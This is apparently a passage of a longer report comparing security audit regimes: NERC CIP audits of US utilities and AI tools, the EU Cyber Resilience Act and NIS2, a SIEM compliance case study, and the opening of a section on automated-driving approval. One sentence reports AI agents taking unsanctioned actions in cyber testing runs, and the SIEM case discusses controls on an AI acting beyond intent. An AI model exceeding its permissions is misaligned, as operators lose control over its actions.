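CIP-004 requires a company to background-check, train and authorise anyone who gets access to its more important grid systems. If the company dismisses someone, it must remove their physical and remote access within 24 hours. The standard also covers access to sensitive information about grid systems, such as network diagrams that would help an intruder. An AI assistant can raise issues with access to both systems and information, because employees may reach a grid system through it or paste a diagram into it.

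NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the current version of CIP-010, covers changes to computers. It requires a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches on each device or group of devices. Someone with authority must approve any change that departs from the baseline. Before making the change, the company must work out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must check that those controls still work and, within 30 days, update the record. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand, where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

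CIP-015, the newest of the four, requires companies to monitor traffic inside a protected network. Older rules concentrate on the network's boundary, so an intruder who gets past it may go unnoticed. FERC approved the standard in June 2025 and told NERC to extend it to access control systems outside the boundary, according to MRO (2026), the regional entity for the Midwest. A second version followed on 10 August 2026, according to *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, an article by the grid-security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) requires control centres to comply first, with a deadline of 2028 on the original schedule.

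### How an audit runs

Suppose a utility's main control centre uses an AI assistant that reads alarms and suggests which circuit breakers to operate. The assistant runs on the utility's own server, which the utility has rated high impact along with the rest of the control centre's systems.

FERC's staff begin an audit by requesting data. They would ask for the utility's list of systems and their ratings, its written procedures, and, for a server, the names of everyone with access and the baseline and change records. They hold webinars and calls to settle the scope of the audit and review the utility's answers. During the visit, which is partly virtual and partly on site, they interview the utility's technical experts, managers and the people who do the daily work. They also inspect equipment in the field and watch utility staff demonstrate procedures.

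Demonstrations and inspections distinguish these audits from a review of documents. If an engineer says that she removes old accounts every week, the auditor can ask to watch her do it. If she has to look up how, the written procedure probably doesn't describe normal practice. An auditor inspecting a substation may also notice a device that isn't on the equipment list.

FERC judges the evidence by its "sufficiency, appropriateness, and validity". As auditors usually use these words, evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, appropriate if it is relevant and comes from a reliable source, and valid if it is what it appears to be. For example, if a utility claims that it removed a dismissed engineer's access in time, a personnel record with the time of dismissal, together with a log from the access system, is appropriate evidence. A manager's email saying "we did this" is much weaker.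 One good example isn't sufficient if 200 people left during the period, and a log that someone typed up the week before the audit isn't valid.

For some requirements, auditors check a sample of records instead of every record, so their findings are subject to the limits of the sampling formula. They can't sample items the utility left off its list, and several of the worst problems lie among those items.

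### Findings, mitigation and penalties

An auditor who finds a gap records a possible violation, and enforcement staff then decide how to handle it. The regions deal with most small lapses without a penalty, as long as the company fixes the problem. More serious cases end in a formal settlement, which NERC files with FERC. In either case the company must mitigate the violation by repairing the fault, taking steps to prevent a repeat and showing evidence that it has done both. Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* explains that the law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, but that actual penalties vary with the risk the violation posed. Companies also report many violations themselves, partly because regulators treat self-reported violations more leniently.

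The best-known case dates from January 2019, when NERC filed a $10 million settlement, a record for the CIP standards, covering 127 violations. NERC rated 13 of the violations a serious risk, 62 moderate and 52 minimal. The regional entities blamed many of the violations on management failings, including weak oversight and poor communication between units. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports widely identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the United States.

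If the reports were right, the penalty was less than four hours of Duke's revenue, which was about $24.5 billion in 2018. A sum that size seems unlikely to change a large company's behaviour by itself. But fixing 127 violations under a regulator's supervision may well have cost more than the penalty, and executives tend to dislike press coverage about hackers and the power supply.

There are fewer headlines about CIP violations now. In 2020, staff at FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing even redacted notices of violations, because the details could help attackers. That's a reasonable worry, but the decision also prevents outsiders from counting each year's violations or seeing how well companies fix them. The main public account of what the audits find is now a short, anonymized report that FERC's staff issue each year.

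### What the auditors found in 2025

FERC's 2025 report covers several companies but doesn't give the exact number. Most of their security processes met the mandatory requirements. The auditors grouped the problems under three headings: ratings, outside contractors and cloud services.

The ratings problem concerned control centres that run power plants. Such a centre must be rated at least medium impact if the generators it controls in one interconnection, meaning one synchronised grid, had a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more at any time in the preceding 12 months. Some companies had left small generators, such as solar panels and batteries on local distribution lines, out of the sum. FERC describes companies running more than 500 of these, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes in one interconnection. (FERC mixes its units here, but 1,700 megavolt-amperes exceeds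 1,500 megawatts at any power factor above about 0.88, and modern solar and battery plants normally run above that.)

These generators average little more than 3 megavolt-amperes each, and losing one would barely affect the grid, but an intruder in the control centre could switch them all off together. A company that doesn't count them may rate the centre low impact, skip most of the CIP rules and still pass every remaining check. FERC had already told companies in 2017 to count such generators, but the problem persisted after eight years of published advice.

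A utility stays responsible when its contractor fails, because NERC's rules don't let it pass on its legal duty. One company had handed most of its compliance programme to an outside firm and never checked the firm's work. Another paid a contractor to review its firewall rules, but the contractor didn't do it, and unneeded connections stayed open. A vendor missed the deadline for testing a system of door locks, which was required every 24 months, and the utility had no way of noticing in time.

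Two companies that used cloud services could not show that they complied with CIP-004 and CIP-010. One ran its door-lock system through a cloud provider, and the other used a cloud service to check the identity of people logging in remotely. Neither had a written agreement on who was responsible for which controls. A utility can't easily check the backgrounds of a cloud provider's staff or record the configuration of machines it never sees. FERC admits that the standards predate cloud computing and "simply do not contemplate" it, and considers it unlikely for now that a company could prove compliance for such systems in the cloud.

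Some vendors had told utilities that their cloud services were CIP compliant. The services restricted entry to buildings as required, but the utilities still failed to meet other standards. Like DNV's certificate for the relay, a vendor's claim does not replace the utility's own duties.

### The 2026 findings

FERC's staff published their next report on 13 October 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, two of the report's three lessons again concern systems that companies had not rated properly.

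In several cases, new solar, wind or battery plants were selling power above the size threshold before anyone had rated their computers. Some of the owners hadn't registered with NERC. They were building in phases and planned to register after the last one, although NERC expects registration as soon as the working phases together cross the threshold. One company operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering and was outside the audit regime during that time, just as a sample drawn from the EU's database would miss an unregistered AI provider.

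The auditors also found two arrangements in which a parent company or a shared contractor monitored and controlled plants for several registered companies from one control centre. Each company rated its own systems low impact, and nobody had assessed the plants as a group, even though together they met the criteria for medium impact.

The remaining lesson concerns AI tools, which FERC's staff found increasingly embedded in environments connected to CIP systems. The staff call them "super intelligence" tools. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* cites ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples from the report. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled the tools' access in different ways. FERC created no new rule and instead tied the issue to the parts of CIP-004 on granting and revoking access and protecting information about grid systems.

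FERC's staff were applying the nearest rule they had, which is fairly reassuring, but CIP-004 is a standard about personnel. A utility can run a background check on an engineer and cancel her badge when she leaves. An AI tool may act through her account, or through its own account that nobody remembers to close, and the standard has no equivalent of a background check for software.

### What an audit can show about an AI tool

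Auditors can find out who had access to the assistant in the control centre and who approved that access. They can compare the software on the server with the baseline and check whether someone authorised each difference. They can also check whether the utility verified where an update came from and tested it before installing it. Once CIP-015 applies, auditors may also be able to use the utility's network monitoring to see whether the assistant tried to connect to machines it had no reason to contact.

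The access lists and logs that CIP auditors ask for are valuable because AI agents sometimes exceed their permissions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber testing runs, one of several incidents that Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* collects. None of these incidents involved a utility, but if one does, investigators will want those records.

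The audit can't establish whether the assistant gives good advice. When the utility changes the software, NERC requires it to check the security controls in two other standards, CIP-005 and CIP-007, which cover such things as firewalls, ports, patches and passwords. Suppose the old version of the assistant recommended the right breaker 97% of the time and the new one does so only 90% of the time. The utility could approve the update, test every security control, record the new version within 30 days and pass its audit. Other NERC standards cover how operators run the grid, and an operator who causes an overload by following bad advice might violate one of those, but by then the overload would already have happened.

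The baseline can also miss changes to a model that runs on the vendor's computers. When the utility installs a new version from the vendor, the software version changes and the whole procedure starts. But the vendor can replace a model on its own computers without changing any of the five recorded items. The product keeps its name, and nobody at the utility files a change request. Ampyx Cyber sells compliance advice and has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but the wording of the standard supports its claim.

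| Change to the assistant | Does the baseline change? | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| The utility installs a new version on its server | Yes | Approval, source check, security tests |
| The vendor swaps the model on its own computers | Usually not | The vendor's notices, if the contract requires any |
| An employee connects it to another data source | Not necessarily | Access approvals and, later, network monitoring |
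| The utility lets it operate breakers as well as suggest | Not necessarily | Access approvals and the CIP-002 rating |
| Someone rewrites its standing instructions | Usually not | Whatever records the utility chose to keep |

The change in the fourth row is the most dangerous, and it may only involve ticking a box in a settings menu. Ampyx Cyber proposes that utilities treat changes like these as reasons to reopen an access approval, and in some cases the CIP-002 rating. The proposal seems right, and it would cost little compared with the rest of the programme. But it is only a consultancy's advice, so an auditor couldn't cite a utility for ignoring it.

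FERC's view of cloud services partly closes the gap for now. A cautious company that can't prove compliance for important systems in the cloud will keep hosted AI models away from them. Utilities will probably face pressure to use hosted models before long, since the strongest models are available mainly as hosted services. NERC has a project under way to allow cloud services under the CIP standards, and its drafters will have to decide what a utility must know about a model that someone else can change overnight.

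The next version of CIP-010, due in 2028, drops the baseline. The utility will have to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of its security controls, and NERC leaves the utility to define which changes those are. Installing new software is still listed as an example. A model update to an AI tool that detects intruders would plausibly count, because the tool is itself a security control. It would be even less clear than it is now whether a change in the vendor's hosted model counts for the assistant that recommends breakers.

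A utility first has to know which AI tools it has. New York has ordered 12 utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by 16 November 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. These reports would give auditors a list to compare with what they find on the network, though the list will go out of date quickly unless someone is assigned to update it.

### Do the audits reward paperwork?

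Critics of rule-by-rule audits argue that companies end up working to satisfy the auditor instead of to improve security. An engineer who is collecting screenshots of patch dates isn't looking for intruders. The burden is large. PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* reports that FERC puts the annual paperwork for the CIP standards at 833,369 hours and about $64.4 million. At 2,000 hours a year per person, that is more than 400 people working full time.

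The cloud cases give the critics some support. The companies failed because they couldn't produce the evidence, and FERC's report doesn't say that anyone could have broken into either system. A badly protected system with excellent records might have fared better. The firewall case weakens the critics' argument, because the contractor never did the review, the utility wasn't checking, and the network was left with unnecessary openings. Records are often the only practical way to find out whether work was done, and a utility that can't say what software it runs will struggle to protect it.

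NERC replies that it no longer monitors every company against every rule in the same way. NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)* explains that each regional entity chooses how often, how deeply and by what means to examine a company according to the risk it poses to the grid. Texas RE's *The Risk-Based Approach to Reliability* describes how staff in one region score a company on 18 factors that reflect what it is and where it sits on the grid. They then consider its behavior, including past violations, equipment failures, internal controls and attitude to compliance. Power Magazine gives the example of two generator operators, one with 5,000 megawatts and one with 100, that should not get the same oversight plan.

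NERC has also made the rules themselves looser. According to Alrich (2020), a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, the last new prescriptive requirement was in a set that NERC finished balloting in 2012. He argues that every new requirement since then has let companies decide what to do based on their own risks, largely because FERC asked for rules that weren't "one-size-fits-all". The patching and configuration rules still have so many deadlines because they are older.

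Risk-based monitoring addresses the complaint about wasted effort well, but it does much less about systems that companies have rated wrongly. The regions decide where to look partly on the basis of what companies report about themselves, and FERC's audits have repeatedly found that some companies get this wrong. A company that mistakenly thinks it is small will look small to its regulator, so it will get fewer visits from people who might notice the mistake. The regulators have recognized this problem, and NERC's monitoring plan for 2027 gives new attention to control over many plants from one place, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

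The same plan lists AI among the reasons for its section on security. But the only part of CIP-004 on its list of priorities is the one about protecting information. The list omits the parts on granting and revoking access, which FERC's staff also tied to AI tools. Regional entities can still examine those parts because they tailor each audit to the company. An auditor who followed the list closely might check whether employees paste network diagrams into a chatbot but not what the chatbot can log in to.

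Looser rules also make an auditor's job harder. It is easy to check whether 35 days have passed, but judging whether a company's plan for its own risks is good enough takes expertise, and two auditors may disagree. Regulators who want companies to collect fewer pointless screenshots have to rely more on such judgments. NERC seems realistic about what it can conclude, warning auditors in its *ERO Enterprise Guide for Internal Controls* that even effective controls "cannot provide absolute assurance of compliance", let alone of security.

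### Do inspections reduce harm?

This effort is worthwhile only if it makes the audited companies safer. When FERC (2015) reviewed the risk-based programme, it asked NERC how it would measure the programme's effectiveness, and NERC's response included its measures of success. The yearly audit reports provide little evidence of whether audits improve safety. FERC's staff found in 2021 that most processes met the requirements but some possible violations remained, and they reported the same in 2025 and 2026 in nearly the same words. These findings are as compatible with audits that make no difference as with audits that work well, since threats and rules keep changing.

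Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of CIP audits. The closest good evidence comes from another field, workplace safety. California's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compares 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the agency hadn't picked.

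Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. The result is persuasive because the workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. Inspectors normally go where accidents have just happened, and accident rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed some of that fall to the inspections.

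Government inspections can therefore reduce harm by a worthwhile amount, but this is weak evidence that audits protect the power grid. Safety inspectors look for hazards such as unguarded saws and missing handrails, which hurt people often and in predictable ways. Hackers, however, search for the weaknesses an inspector missed. Fixing 90% of the hazards in a workshop should prevent many injuries, but closing 90% of the openings in a network may only send an intruder to another one. On the other hand, many attackers use well-known weaknesses for which patches already exist, and the CIP rules are aimed at those.

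A study like the Californian one would be almost impossible to repeat with blackouts or break-ins as the outcome, because they are too rare. Suppose 1% of companies suffer a serious intrusion each year and audits cut that to 0.9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of company-years needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0.991) ÷ (0.01 − 0.009)²

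or roughly 148,000. With 1,500 companies split into two equal groups, the study would last about two hundred years.

Researchers could instead measure missing patches, which are more common than intrusions. If 20% of devices lack an important patch and audits reduce this to 15%, the same formula gives a required sample of about 900 devices in each group. The true number would be several times higher, because devices at the same company tend to share faults, but it would still be manageable. The regions could pick some companies at random for an early audit, then scan devices at those companies and at others still waiting. Fewer missing patches wouldn't prove that there were fewer intrusions, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

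Under risk-based monitoring, regulators choose companies to audit because they look risky, so the audited and unaudited groups differ from the start, and comparing them doesn't show what the audits added. Assigning even a tenth of audits at random would allow a fair comparison. It would also send auditors to some of the supposedly small companies that rated their own control centres low impact.

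## Connected products and critical operators under EU cybersecurity law

The EU also audits power companies, and it regulates the equipment they buy. If a European utility installs the Siemens relay, two laws apply. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires Siemens to show that the relay is secure enough to sell, and then to keep fixing its flaws. The NIS2 directive requires the utility to manage its own security and let national authorities inspect it. The CRA is a product law with a CE mark, like the AI Act, while NIS2 is closer to the regime for the American grid.

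### What a maker has to show

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the text of the CRA, covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. This includes phones, firewalls, industrial controllers and most apps, but not cars, aircraft and medical devices, which have their own rules. Software that customers use purely as an online service generally comes under NIS2 instead. But if a product needs a remote service to work, such as the server that lets someone open a smart lock from the office, the maker must secure that service too.

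Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act lists 13 security properties, and the maker decides from its own risk assessment which of them apply. For example, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings must be secure. The annex also gives the maker eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. These include keeping a list of the product's software components, fixing flaws without delay, testing regularly and distributing updates securely. The duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

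The CRA deals with updates better than the relay's IEC 61850 certificate, which covers only one firmware version. Under the CRA, a security update that lowers risk without changing the product's intended purpose generally doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the conformity assessment each time it fixes a flaw.

### Who assesses which product

The CRA sorts products into four groups, and the group determines how much outside checking a product gets.

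| Group | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Everything not listed below | The maker's own declaration |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, routers, smart door locks | The maker's own declaration if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | A notified body, or a European cybersecurity certificate |
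| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards | A European cybersecurity certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The list of important products puts baby monitors in class I but leaves out protective relays, so Siemens could assess its own relay. Lawmakers chose products that protect other products, such as firewalls, and products that could harm many people if someone took control of them. Leaving out relays looks backwards, since a hacked relay can black out a town, but a utility has engineers and its own regulator, whereas parents can't test a baby monitor. That is a reasonable defence for large utilities, though a small distribution company may not know much more about how a relay works inside than a parent knows about a baby monitor.

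A maker that needs a notified body can either submit its design for type examination or have the body approve and monitor its whole quality system. In a type examination, the body reviews the technical documentation, examines specimens and runs tests. The maker then declares that every unit matches the approved type, and it must get the body's approval for any change that may affect conformity. The body must also periodically audit how the maker handles vulnerabilities, so type examination covers the maker's conduct as well as the design.

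A separate law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, provides for European cybersecurity certificates at three levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". The CRA generally requires at least "substantial". One scheme for products is already running, based on the Common Criteria, an older international method for evaluating security. The Commission still has to specify how far a certificate under this scheme counts towards the CRA, and plans to do so in the last quarter of 2026, according to its implementation page, *Cyber Resilience Act*.

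### Standards, again

The CRA applies in full from 11 December 2027. Whether makers of class I products can then assess themselves depends on standards that are late, as are those for the AI Act. The Commission requested the standards from three European standards bodies in early 2025. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the general standards were due by the end of August 2026 and the product-specific ones by the end of October. In July the Commission proposed extending both deadlines by two months. Makers can't rely on a standard until the Commission has cited it, so they would have to wait longer even if the standards were delivered on time.

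The delay is much shorter than the one for AI, and the drafts are further along. ETSI, one of the three bodies, has put 17 standards into formal approval for products ranging from routers to connected toys, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *State of play*. It is probably easier to agree on how a router should check a password than on how much bias a hiring tool may have.

If the standard for a class I product isn't usable by December 2027, its maker will need a notified body or a suitable certificate. Member states could start designating notified bodies for the CRA only in June 2026, and they are supposed to try to have enough by 11 December 2026. A shortage would delay sales of ordinary products. Makers can avoid the problem for a while by selling early, because a product on the market before the December 2027 deadline is exempt from the main requirements until its maker substantially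 modifies it.

The Commission also proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026. Under the proposal, certification would stay voluntary unless another law requires it, and schemes would address only technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). Limiting schemes to technical risks would settle a dispute that has delayed a certificate for cloud services, which some governments wanted to cover more than technical matters. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027. The later date seems right, since Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position in June, according to the legislation tracker BILL's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

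### Reporting since September 2026

One part of the CRA already applies. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that, since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

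The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report also goes to a national incident response team. That team can delay sharing it with other countries if doing so would be risky, for instance because a fix is only days away. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith doesn't have to be reported unless someone is using it in attacks.

Unlike the rest of the CRA, the reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027. So if attackers are exploiting a flaw in a relay sold in 2019, the manufacturer has a day to report it, even though the manufacturer may never have to show that the relay meets Annex I.

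The company that uses the product may also have to report the same attack. *A Look at Two Cyber Reporting Processes* (Ritterskamp, 2026) gives the example of a flawed industrial controller at an American water utility. The maker would report the flaw to the EU if it also sells the controller there, and the utility might have to report the disruption to the US government under rules that were still unfinished in September. A utility in the EU would report under NIS2, which also sets deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for significant incidents. The two reports contain different information because the maker knows which versions have the flaw, while the utility knows which pumps stopped.

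### Counting CRA conformity towards the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the CRA's requirements and the maker's CRA declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The maker must still show the product's accuracy and robustness separately.

The company with the CV-ranking tool could use this rule if it sells the tool as software that employers install. If employers only open the tool in a browser, the CRA probably doesn't apply and the company has to prove the tool's security under the AI Act alone, even though the security risks may be nearly the same.

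The maker normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. Because the AI Act allows self-assessment for most high-risk uses, lawmakers added an exception to keep some important products from escaping outside assessment. For example, a company that sells an AI system for managing networks, used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, can assess it alone under the AI Act. But network management systems are in class I of the CRA, so a notified body has to assess the system's cybersecurity unless the company has fully applied the relevant standards or an accepted equivalent.

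### Preparing an AI security product

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a small security firm in Cyprus, is preparing its product SEUXDR for the Act. SEUXDR is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from a customer's computers and looks for signs of an attack. A language model reads the alerts and chooses a response, which software on the affected computer carries out if the command is on an approved list. Fixed rules take over if the model is unavailable or chooses an action outside its approved playbook.

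Six engineers began the work in October 2025, using CYBERFORT, an open-source platform that the EU helped to fund. They first defined the product to include the management software, the AI component and the programs installed on customers' computers, but not the customers' operating systems, log sources or infrastructure. They then registered each component, ran five scanning tools and collected existing evidence such as old penetration tests. They linked each risk to the controls that reduce it, the company policies behind those controls and the CRA obligations they help meet. After listing the gaps, they exported a set of reports for management.

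The team identified 30 risks, 12 of them critical, and matched them with 65 controls. CYBERFORT divides the CRA into 42 objectives, and the team covered 27 of them. The AI functions accounted for only four of the risks but needed 14 controls, as many as any other area of the product.

One critical risk is that the AI behaves in a way nobody intended. It might, for instance, mistake a nightly backup for data theft and cut a server off from the network. The controls fall under the company's policies on risk, change management and information security, and include human approval for the most powerful actions and a record of every change to the playbook. They help meet the CRA requirement that a product should do as little harm as possible to other devices and networks. The evidence consists of logs of the AI's decisions, records of human approvals, a test report for the kill switch and a playbook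 for undoing the AI's actions.

An assessor could check all of this, and it's good evidence that the company can stop the model and reverse its actions. But it doesn't include a measured error rate, so the file could look the same whether the model wrongly isolates a server once in every 50 alerts or once in every 5,000.

The team also rehearsed reporting an exploited vulnerability, using an invented one, and finished well within 24 hours. The rehearsal showed that only one person had an account on ENISA's platform, nobody had written a message to customers and there was no procedure for legal sign-off. The team fixed all three within a week. This seems the most useful part of the exercise for other companies, because it took little effort and would have saved hours in a real attack.

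Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the company mostly lacked documents, and that the security measures usually existed already. That may be true, but an internal team working through a questionnaire will find a missing policy much more easily than a security flaw it has already overlooked.

In *CYBERFORT*, Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they studied one product from one company in one country, and that no notified body or outside auditor looked at the results. They write that matching controls to objectives shows preparation but doesn't guarantee conformity. Because Clone Systems also develops the platform, they call the trial only an "existence proof". Pilots at three other companies were unfinished. The 15 objectives outside the 27 remained as gaps to close, and the declaration of conformity was still waiting for legal review.

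The choice of procedure is a bigger problem than any of these. The team planned for Clone Systems to self-assess SEUXDR. SIEM systems are in class I, so self-assessment normally requires fully applied standards or an accepted equivalent, and the harmonised standards weren't ready. Makers of free and open-source software in class I or II may also self-assess if they publish their technical documentation, an option the case study doesn't discuss. SEUXDR might qualify because its code is in open-source repositories, but Clone Systems would have to publish the documentation where attackers could read it.

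Most small firms are probably further behind. Kekatos and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Szedlak, Reinemann and Hatzelmann in which only 12.3% of small and medium-sized companies had heard of the CRA, compared with 83.5% of very large ones.

### How NIS2 supervises operators

NIS2 covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures in areas such as access control, backups, incident handling and supplier security. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. The directive doesn't set a fixed deadline for evaluating patches, as NERC does with its 35-day limit, so an inspector has to judge whether a utility patches fast enough for the risk.

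How an organisation is supervised depends on whether it is classed as essential or important. Large companies in the most critical sectors, such as energy, are essential. Some providers are essential whatever their size, such as those that run the internet's domain name system. Medium-sized companies in the most critical sectors are usually classed as important, as are medium and large ones in sectors such as food and postal services. Most small companies are exempt.

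Authorities can inspect an essential entity even when nothing suggests it is breaking the rules. They can make random checks, order regular or targeted security audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that the entity follows its own policies. After a serious incident, they can order an extra audit. An independent auditor may carry out the audits, and the entity usually pays for targeted ones. Authorities have most of the same powers over important entities, but can use them only once they have some evidence or indication that the entity is breaking the rules. An important entity may therefore never be inspected if it hides its problems well or hasn't noticed them.

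Authorities can order a company to carry out an auditor's recommendations. The maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. As a last resort, a court or authority can temporarily bar the chief executive of an essential company from managing it.

NIS2 is an audit regime, but how often audits happen depends on the country. It sets no minimum number of inspections and lets authorities set priorities by risk. It is also a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026) noted early in 2026 that some states still hadn't fully done so.

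The national laws also differ. Belgium requires essential entities to undergo regular assessments, and a certificate from an accredited body can meet this requirement. Germany requires operators of critical facilities to prove every three years that they comply. A power company active in both countries has to prove compliance under two systems, though its duties are supposed to be the same in both. The Commission's January package includes changes to NIS2's rules on certification and cross-border supervision, according to LexisNexis' *EU Cybersecurity Package 2026* (2026).

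### The electricity network code

For electricity, the EU has added a network code on cybersecurity, a regulation in force since June 2024. It concerns attacks that could disrupt power flows between countries. National authorities use an index to identify companies whose failure would have a high or critical impact on those flows. High-impact companies must meet minimum controls, and critical-impact companies must also meet more advanced ones. Much of the detail will come after EU-wide risk assessments.

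Early drafts relied more on certificates. ENTSO-E and EU DSO entity's *Recommendations for the European Commission on a Network Code on cybersecurity* (2021) proposed that grid companies hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, or prove they had an equivalent. The drafters also wanted a product assurance scheme so that grid companies could easily buy secure equipment. Some grid companies objected that the certificate shows only that a security control exists, not how well it works (its "maturity"). Others already had to follow different national schemes and didn't want to pay for two.

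The adopted code doesn't make that certificate compulsory. A country may check its critical-impact companies through inspections by the authority, independent audits or peer reviews among the companies. Peer reviewers know how a control room works, but companies might go easy on each other, which is presumably why the authority has to supervise the reviews.

### What each law misses

Under Article 6 of the CRA, a product has to be secure only if its owner installs, maintains and updates it properly. This is fair to makers, but it means that a relay can be open to attack while its declaration of conformity remains correct. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker with stolen administrator credentials can change the settings of grid devices or disable their protections without being noticed at the network's edge.

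In December 2025, poor configuration helped attackers break into the networks of about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damage equipment. Some of the devices still had factory-set passwords. The CRA should make poor configuration rarer by requiring new products to have secure default settings. It can't stop an engineer from later choosing a weak password or giving a contractor too much access, so NIS2 inspectors have to look for these mistakes.

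NIS2 has the opposite weakness, because a careful operator can still depend on a flawed product. In March 2019, an attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls of sPower, an American renewable energy company, and made them restart repeatedly. Control links failed in three states, creating a 500-megawatt "blind spot" in the grid, although no customers lost power (Bohigas-Daranas et al.). The firewalls' maker had already released a fix, so faster patching would have prevented this attack. But if attackers find a flaw before the maker does, even a well-run utility has no patch to install.

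This gets worse as equipment ages, and a relay may stay in service for 25 years. The support period should reflect how long customers will use the product, but the maker sets it. The European Parliament and Council note in the recitals that industrial control systems often last much longer than five years. If the maker chooses 15 years, the utility has to protect the relay without new fixes for the last ten years or replace it early.

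The two laws do connect in places. NIS2 makes operators responsible for the security of their supply chains and allows member states to require them to use certified products. The CRA leaves buyers free to demand more than the legal minimum. For example, a utility could ask Siemens for the list of software components in the relay, so that it can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device. The CRA requires the maker to draw up that list but not to give it to customers. A national grid operator can probably get the list by requiring it in the contract, but a town utility that buys 20 relays may have to accept whatever the maker offers.

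## Automated driving in Europe, the United States and Canada

Cars need type approval in Europe, so a carmaker cannot declare by itself that its cars comply, as Siemens can for its relay under the Cyber Resilience Act. In the United States and Canada, carmakers certify their own cars.

Tesla's supervised driving system has been through both procedures. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (FSD) but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in autumn 2026. Since November 2022, Tesla has offered it to any owner of a suitable car in the United States or Canada who pays for it. The Netherlands became the first European country to allow it, on 10 April 2026.

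### How a car reaches the road

A maker that wants to sell a new model in the EU takes a representative car and its documents to a national approval authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands or KBA in Germany. The authority, or a testing company it has designated, checks the car against several dozen rules on features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The other member states normally have to accept the resulting type approval. The maker chooses which authority to use and pays for the work.

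In the United States, the manufacturer puts a label on each car certifying that it meets federal safety standards. No federal standard covers how well a car should drive itself in a town, so Tesla's label does not cover how FSD drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead enforces a general duty to recall any vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In Canada, the manufacturer puts a national safety mark on the car and keeps test records, which Transport Canada can inspect. Since 2018, the transport minister has also been able to order a recall.

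Some states and provinces require permission before automated cars can use their roads. California requires a permit to run driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Since 2024, British Columbia has banned the use of cars that drive without constant human supervision.

### The UN rules

Many of Europe's technical rules for cars come from a UN forum called WP.29. Countries that apply one of its regulations accept each other's approvals under it. The United States and Canada don't take part in this arrangement because they don't approve cars in advance. Four of the regulations matter most for automated driving.

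| UN regulation | Subject | What the authority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | Driver assistance, with the driver always responsible | The system in a type of vehicle |
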